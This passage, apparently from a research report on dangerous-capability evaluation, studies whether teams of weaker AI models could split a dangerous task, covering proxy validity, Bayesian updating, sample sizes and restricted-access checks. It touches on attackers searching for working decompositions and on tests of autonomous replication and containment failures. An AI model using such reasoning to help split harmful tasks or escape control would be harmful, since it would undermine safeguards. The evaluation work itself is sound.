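If all three are true, weak models could probably share the work of the target capability too. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the term *external validity* for how far evaluation results can serve as a proxy for a model's behaviour elsewhere. Transfer is the same idea applied to decomposition tests.

No published study appears to have measured decomposability on both a proxy task and the dangerous capability it stands in for. The evidence on whether results transfer therefore comes from harmless tasks and expert judgement.

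### Did the weak team really divide the proxy task?

Only an end-to-end score can show that weaker models completed the whole task together. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which grades studies of whether AI could escape human control, applies a similar standard. Under its criteria, a test of autonomous replication is insufficient if it covers only isolated subtasks and never joins them.

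A team can also score better for reasons unrelated to sharing the work. One is extra computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found another in an experiment where each agent saw a different part of the evidence. Agents that debated did better than a group that used less computing and answered independently. But they did worse than a placebo group, whose messages had mismatched content, and worse than random guessing among the four options. The exchange of evidence therefore can't explain the debaters' lead over the independent group. A placebo group like this would be useful in any decomposition test.

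Even a real success holds only for the models tested. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compares three models with the same score on an index of general ability. On a set of web-research questions, one copy of GPT-5.2 scored 45% and the best team of copies scored 48%. One copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 34%, and the best team of copies also scored 48%. Someone who tested only one of these models would have misjudged how much teamwork helps the other.

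### Do the proxy and the threat share the right features?

The same researchers ran nine models, alone and in four kinds of team, on several benchmarks with matched computing budgets. On questions about company finances, the average score rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a team with a coordinator. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, the average fell from 56.8% to 28.2% with the same kind of team, and to 17.0% when the agents could not communicate.

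The researchers attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. Different agents can study a company's revenue, costs and market separately. Making an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in order, and the agents wasted effort by dividing them up, with one looking up the recipe, another checking the inventory and a third making the item.

The researchers also gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1. The finance questions scored 0.407 and the Minecraft task 0.419, which are nearly identical, even though teamwork had its most extreme effects on these two benchmarks. A proxy can therefore match the target on an overall rating and still give the wrong answer. The rating also depends partly on how much teamwork lowered performance, which is unknown for an untested target.

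Two harmless tasks can differ in which part of the work needs a strong model. Dong and colleagues found that a weak planner did more damage than a weak executor on everyday office tasks. On the web-research questions, weak helpers did more damage than a weak coordinator. A strong coordinator with weak helpers scored 19% with OpenAI's models, 37% with Anthropic's and 18% with Google's, while a weak coordinator with strong helpers scored 21%, 42% and 23%. These differences are small for a set of 100 questions, but all three go the same way. If the target resembles the office tasks, web research would be a misleading proxy for it.

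The amount of background material in a task may matter as much as its steps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a simplified mathematical model in which an agent makes more errors as the text it must keep in view grows. Giving each subtask to a fresh agent avoids those errors but adds a penalty at every handoff. Whether the team outperforms a single agent depends on how much text there is at the start, how fast it grows and how large each handoff penalty is. If the model is right, the same division could fail on a short version of a task and succeed on a long one. An experimenter should therefore match the proxy to the target in volume of material as well as structure.

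### Does the threat add a bottleneck?

An accurate result on the proxy can be irrelevant if the real task includes a step the proxy lacks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists "deployment bottlenecks" among the main reasons benchmark results fail to carry over. These are specific failures that severely limit an agent's usefulness in practice, even as its overall scores rise.

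What an extra step does to decomposability depends on who finds it hard. Take the earlier example, in which the weak model completes 10% of tasks, the weak team 45% and the strong model 60%, for a PGR of 0.7. Now add a step at which the strong model succeeds half the time, and the weak models succeed 2% of the time whether alone or in a team. The three scores become 0.2%, 0.9% and 30%, and

PGR = (0.9 − 0.2) / (30 − 0.2) = 0.02

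so the task hardly decomposes at all. If instead everyone succeeds at the extra step 10% of the time, the scores become 1%, 4.5% and 6%, and the PGR is still 0.7. The threat is less likely to succeed, but it depends no more on a strong model than before.

Many real obstacles hinder a strong model as much as a team of weaker ones. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that an AI can write propaganda without having an audience that trusts it, and can explain an experiment without having the materials. Such obstacles are good reasons to think that a threat is remote, but not that it needs a strong model.

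Two biology studies suggest that a model can help much more with writing a protocol than with the laboratory work that comes later. In a study cited by CSIS, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol of people with only the internet. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed far less benefit than that result alone would have suggested, although the two studies are not directly comparable.

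People, such as trained laboratory staff, may also be able to remove a bottleneck. CSIS compares an attacker's existing money, skills and equipment to rungs already in place on a ladder. So whether an extra step is a bottleneck depends on the attacker.

### What a failure proves

The corresponding argument for safety would be that weak models can't complete the target task by dividing it among themselves, because teams of them failed on the proxy, and the target has the same relevant features and offers no easier route.

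The premises of the argument from failure are harder to establish than those of the argument from success. One working decomposition proves that a proxy task can be split, but a failure shows only that the divisions the experimenter tried did not work. On the web-research questions, agents that could not communicate scored about 35% lower than a single agent, in relative terms, while agents that debated scored 9% higher. A researcher who had tested only the first arrangement would have concluded that these questions don't suit a team.

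Suppose that a share f of all plausible decompositions would work and that the experimenter tries n of them at random. The chance of missing every working one is

(1 − f)^n

If one decomposition in 100 works, an experimenter who tries five has a 95% chance of finding none that work, while an attacker who tries 300 has only a 5% chance of finding none. Five failures are compatible even with 45% of decompositions working, since all five tries would still fail about 5% of the time (0.55^5).

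As discussed in an earlier section, if models fail on a proxy that is easier to divide than the real task, that is fairly good evidence that they would fail on the real task too. But the evidence applies only to the models and the way of dividing the work that were tested, and an attacker can change both. Attackers may also train their models for one subtask or wait for better models.

*SCOPE* (2026) describes a method that breaks written policies into simple conditions for a model to check. On four harmless tasks, five models gained accuracy on average when they used these decompositions, and two of them roughly matched much more expensive reasoning models that worked on the undivided tasks. These gains show transfer between models rather than between tasks. They suggest that once somebody has found a good decomposition, many people with different models could use it without having to find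 their own.

The attacker's advantage is smaller when each attempt takes more time or resources. An attacker can realistically try 300 plans when each test is a program that runs in minutes, but not when each is a two-week experiment. The advantage also exists only if the attacker can recognise a plan that works. However, an attacker may be able to practise on a harmless proxy first, as the experimenter did.

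### Updating on one or two proxies

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an idea of how much a result should change someone's mind. Suppose that an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that weak models can split the threat. Suppose also that a weak team splits the proxy with probability 0.8 if they can and 0.4 if they can't. After a success on the proxy, the probability that the threat can be split is

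(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

and after a failure it is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

With these numbers, a failure moves the estimate further than a success does, which seems to contradict the point about attackers needing only one working plan. The reason is that the example assumes a thorough search. Suppose instead that 0.8 and 0.4 are the chances that a working decomposition of the proxy exists, and that the experimenter finds it only half the time. The chances of success drop to 0.4 and 0.2. A success still gives 67%, because it is still twice as likely if the threat can be split. But a failure now gives

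(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.43

which is barely below the 50% that the expert started with. If the experimenter finds only one working decomposition in four, a failure leaves the estimate at 47%. A poor search takes away most of what a failure is worth and leaves the value of a success unchanged.

A second proxy helps if it provides independent evidence. Two independent successes give

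0.8² / (0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.80

The starting probability cancels out of the calculation because it is 50%. If the results are fully correlated, so that the second proxy always agrees with the first, the probability after two successes is still only 67%. If the second proxy copies the first proxy's result half the time and is independent otherwise, the probability is 72%. Two sets of capture-the-flag exercises with the same agent software, planner and kind of planted flaw are probably almost fully correlated. A set of exercises and a laboratory task with a different bottleneck would be more independent.

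The starting estimate matters too. An expert who began at 10% would reach only 18% after one success. The weakest parts of the calculation are the probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, which nobody has measured for any real threat. An expert who thought the proxy was equally likely to split in both cases should ignore the result.

### Vaccaro and colleagues' validation method

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to replace such guesses with measurements. Experts rate every task on the same list of features, which places each task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Their example has 18 features: four aspects of the thinking involved, six fields of knowledge, four kinds of resources and four aspects of risk. Researchers then test whether results on a proxy predict results on other tasks within a chosen distance. They may extend the finding to more distant tasks, such as the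 real threat, only if those predictions are good enough.

Their suggested standard is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, where

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

and "out-of-sample" means that the researchers calculate it on tasks they did not use to build the predictions. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the predictions are no better than guessing the average every time.

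A threshold of 0.25 is low for this purpose, because it leaves up to three quarters of the variance unexplained. At that threshold, the typical error is still √0.75 ≈ 0.87 times the error from guessing the average. If PGR varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, a prediction of 0.3 would have a 95% range from about −0.2 to 0.8. That range includes both tasks that weak models can't share and tasks on which they nearly match a strong model.

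The appendix to the proposal sets an even weaker standard, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, or an R² of about 0.06. Researchers would also have to measure uplift on the target task itself, which proxies are supposed to avoid. In practice, they could do this only for milder targets.

The worked example in the appendix shows how far the method is from practical use. For two tasks with ratings a and b on each feature, and a weight w for how much the feature matters, the similarity is

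S = Σ(w × a × b) / (Σ(w × a) × Σ(w × b))

Doubling every weight halves the similarity score, although the tasks haven't changed. The two tasks in the example score 1.08 with every weight at 1/18 and 0.06 with every weight at 1. The usual cosine formula would avoid this problem because it divides by the lengths of the two lists of ratings. Vaccaro and colleagues report a similarity of 0.78 and convert it to an 88% chance that the proxy is valid, but their formula would give two tasks with zero similarity a 68% chance. They chose its coefficients for illustration and say all the details need testing, so the 88% is not evidence about any real proxy.

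Passing the R² threshold can also give false confidence outside the tested range. The statistical model in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* predicts how well an AI model or team will do from features of the task, the model and the team. It reached an out-of-sample R² of 0.373, above the 0.25 threshold, and correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. But those cases came from benchmarks also used to fit it, and the researchers acknowledge that predicting scores on a new benchmark is much harder. When they tested three newer AI models, the statistical model predicted that the same kind of team would be best for all three, and it was wrong each time.

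The predictive model reached an R² of 0.360 using only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. Adding details of how the agents worked together raised it only to 0.373. A predictive model can therefore have a high R² for scores but very little ability to predict the effect of dividing the work.

### Adapting the method to decomposition

Vaccaro and colleagues designed their method to predict uplift, but a decomposition test needs predictions of PGR. The simplest adaptation is to predict the scores of the weak model, the weak team and the strong model separately, then calculate PGR from those predictions. Researchers can then trace an error in the predicted PGR to the scores that were mispredicted, and the method still works when the gap between the strong and weak models is too small for a meaningful PGR.

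The list of features must also change. It should start from the features compared in the earlier section, such as dependent steps and the consequences of failure, rather than from fields of knowledge such as chemistry and physics.

But an overall similarity score is a poor way to combine them, because it averages over features. Close matches on 17 features can hide a large difference on the one that contains the bottleneck. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach that suits bottlenecks better. It rates 16,108 test questions on 18 scales of difficulty, such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge, and 15 language models on the same scales. In a simplified example, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0) because its second ability is 2 and the question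 demands 4, however strong its other abilities are.

In the same notation, suppose a second model has abilities (1, 4, 2, 2) and a task demands (0, 4, 4, 0). Neither model can do the task alone, but together they can if it splits into one part that needs only the second ability and another that needs only the third. If a single step needs both abilities at once, the team also fails.

The Volume scale covers questions that are hard only because there is a lot to do, such as ten easy additions that count as correct only if all ten are right. Weak models can divide that kind of work among themselves much more easily than a single demanding step. Zhou and colleagues tested individual questions rather than long tasks, so their scales would need an addition to cover how steps depend on each other.

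### A study of transfer

The following design would use only harmless tasks to test whether researchers can predict decomposability as tasks become more realistic.

The researchers begin with four families of tasks about running an imaginary museum, each with a different main difficulty. In the first, an agent balances a year of accounts in which every month depends on the last. In the second, it searches thousands of catalogue records for a single error. In the third, it edits a long guidebook so that the facts agree throughout. In the fourth, it orders supplies in a closed simulation with little money and no refunds. Because the main difficulties differ, the results are more independent than they would be from four versions of one task.

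| Stage | Tasks | What the researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 40 from each family | Measure how each arm's score depends on the task's features |
| New tasks | 10 more from each family | Predict each arm's score, then test |
| Mixed difficulties | 40 that combine two bottlenecks | Predict, then test |
| Whole projects | 40 simulated projects with many stages and events that force a change of plan | Predict, then test |

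Every task goes through the five arms described earlier and a sixth, in which the strong model gets the human plan. With one attempt per arm, 280 tasks × 6 arms = 1,680 runs.

Before the first run, the researchers fix the models, tools, budgets, scoring rules and how large the gap must be for PGR to be meaningful. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests labelling every resource as controlled, approximately matched, measured but unmatched, or unreported. The researchers should label money, tokens and attempts this way, and leave nothing important unreported. They also have several people write plans independently, try them all on practice tasks, and use the best in the main runs, which makes the search for decompositions more like an attacker's. They should publish how many plans they tried.

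Separate people write the held-out tasks and don't show them to the forecasters. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) similarly trains a predictor on three programming benchmarks and tests it on a fourth, leaving out any agent whose language model or supporting software was not in the predictor's training data. A stricter test would hold out some models too, since an attacker may use one that did not exist when the study began.

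The forecasts must beat a simple baseline that uses only each model's general ability and its average score in the calibration stage; otherwise, the features have added nothing. If the forecasts hold for new tasks but fail for mixed difficulties or whole projects, the researchers have learned how far the forecasts transfer. If they hold at every stage, the case for extending them to the real threat is stronger, but extending them still requires judgement because the threat lies beyond the last stage.

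The study could expose bad forecasts but could not establish an R² for PGR, because each family of tasks provides only one PGR. An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. A study would need about 29 held-out families, each with its own set of arms, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero. Several research groups would probably have to pool their results.

### How many tasks the study needs

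Suppose that the weak model alone completes 20% of tasks and the weak team 40%. If the two arms attempt different tasks, the number each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² = 78

or about 80. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance for safety studies, because overlooking a danger costs more than a false alarm. That raises the number to about 130. Two of the benchmarks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* had only 20 tasks per arm, which gave margins of about 20 percentage points either way.

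The arms can share tasks, and this usually reduces the number. Let b be the share of tasks that only the team completes, and c the share that only the lone model completes. The number of tasks is then approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

If success in one arm is independent of success in the other, b is 0.32, c is 0.12, and the test still needs 78 tasks. In practice, the same tasks tend to be easy for both arms. If the team completes nearly everything that the lone model does, so that b is 0.22 and c is 0.02, about 40 tasks are enough. Two unpaired arms would need about 160 different tasks in total. Since writing good tasks takes a lot of work, pairing is better unless one arm could leak information to the other.

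Repeated attempts at the same task provide less information than attempts at new tasks. With m attempts per task and a correlation of ρ between attempts at the same task, each attempt provides 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) as much information as an attempt at a new task. Ten attempts at each of eight tasks make 80 runs, but if ρ is 0.5, they provide about as much information as one attempt at each of 15 tasks.

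Detecting a gain is also easier than measuring PGR precisely. With 80 different tasks in each arm and scores of 10%, 45% and 60%, the PGR of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0.43 to 0.97.

A claim of safety takes the most data. A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that teamwork has no effect, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing whether any effect falls within limits that the researchers set beforehand. If both arms really complete 20% of tasks, an experimenter who wants an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 10 percentage points needs

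(1.645 + 0.84)² × (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² = 198

tasks per arm, and even then the conclusion covers only the decompositions in the study.

### A final check under restricted access

After all the harmless stages, a government could let authorised staff run one last test on something much closer to the real threat. The main reason is that nothing else tests the last extrapolation directly. A specialist may overlook a bottleneck that becomes obvious in the first hour of work, or fear one that turns out to be trivial. A few such checks would also begin to replace the assumed 0.8 and 0.4 with measurements. CSIS recommends that the US Congress fund secure cyber ranges, controlled biological facilities and access for independent evaluators, which such a check would need.

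The argument against a restricted check is that success would produce a working way to divide a dangerous task among widely available models. Copies might leak, and attackers would learn from even a rumour of success that the search is worthwhile. CSIS concludes from the containment failures of 2026 that safe tests should not perfectly reproduce real conditions, and notes that they can't. A restricted check would therefore still be a proxy that differs from the real threat, and outsiders could not examine it. It would probably include only one or a few tasks, far below the sample sizes above.

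Whether the check is worth the risk depends on whether its result could change a decision. Suppose that officials would restrict access to a group of weak models if they thought it more likely than not that those models could split the threat. Suppose also that the check succeeds with probability 0.9 if the models can and 0.1 if they can't. If the harmless stages have left the estimate at 80%, a failed check would lower it to

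(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

and officials would leave access open. If the estimate is already 95%, a failed check would lower it only to 68%, and they would restrict access either way. Running the check would then create a hazard for nothing.

Where the result could matter, a narrower check is usually better. If experts disagree about only one step, staff can test that step with correct inputs and leave the others undone. This tests the suspected bottleneck without producing a complete solution, though it doesn't show whether the whole chain would work. In cybersecurity, staff could run the check on an isolated range and erase the range afterward. In biology, they should replace any dangerous material with a harmless one. If no harmless material poses the same difficulty, the case against running the check is much stronger.
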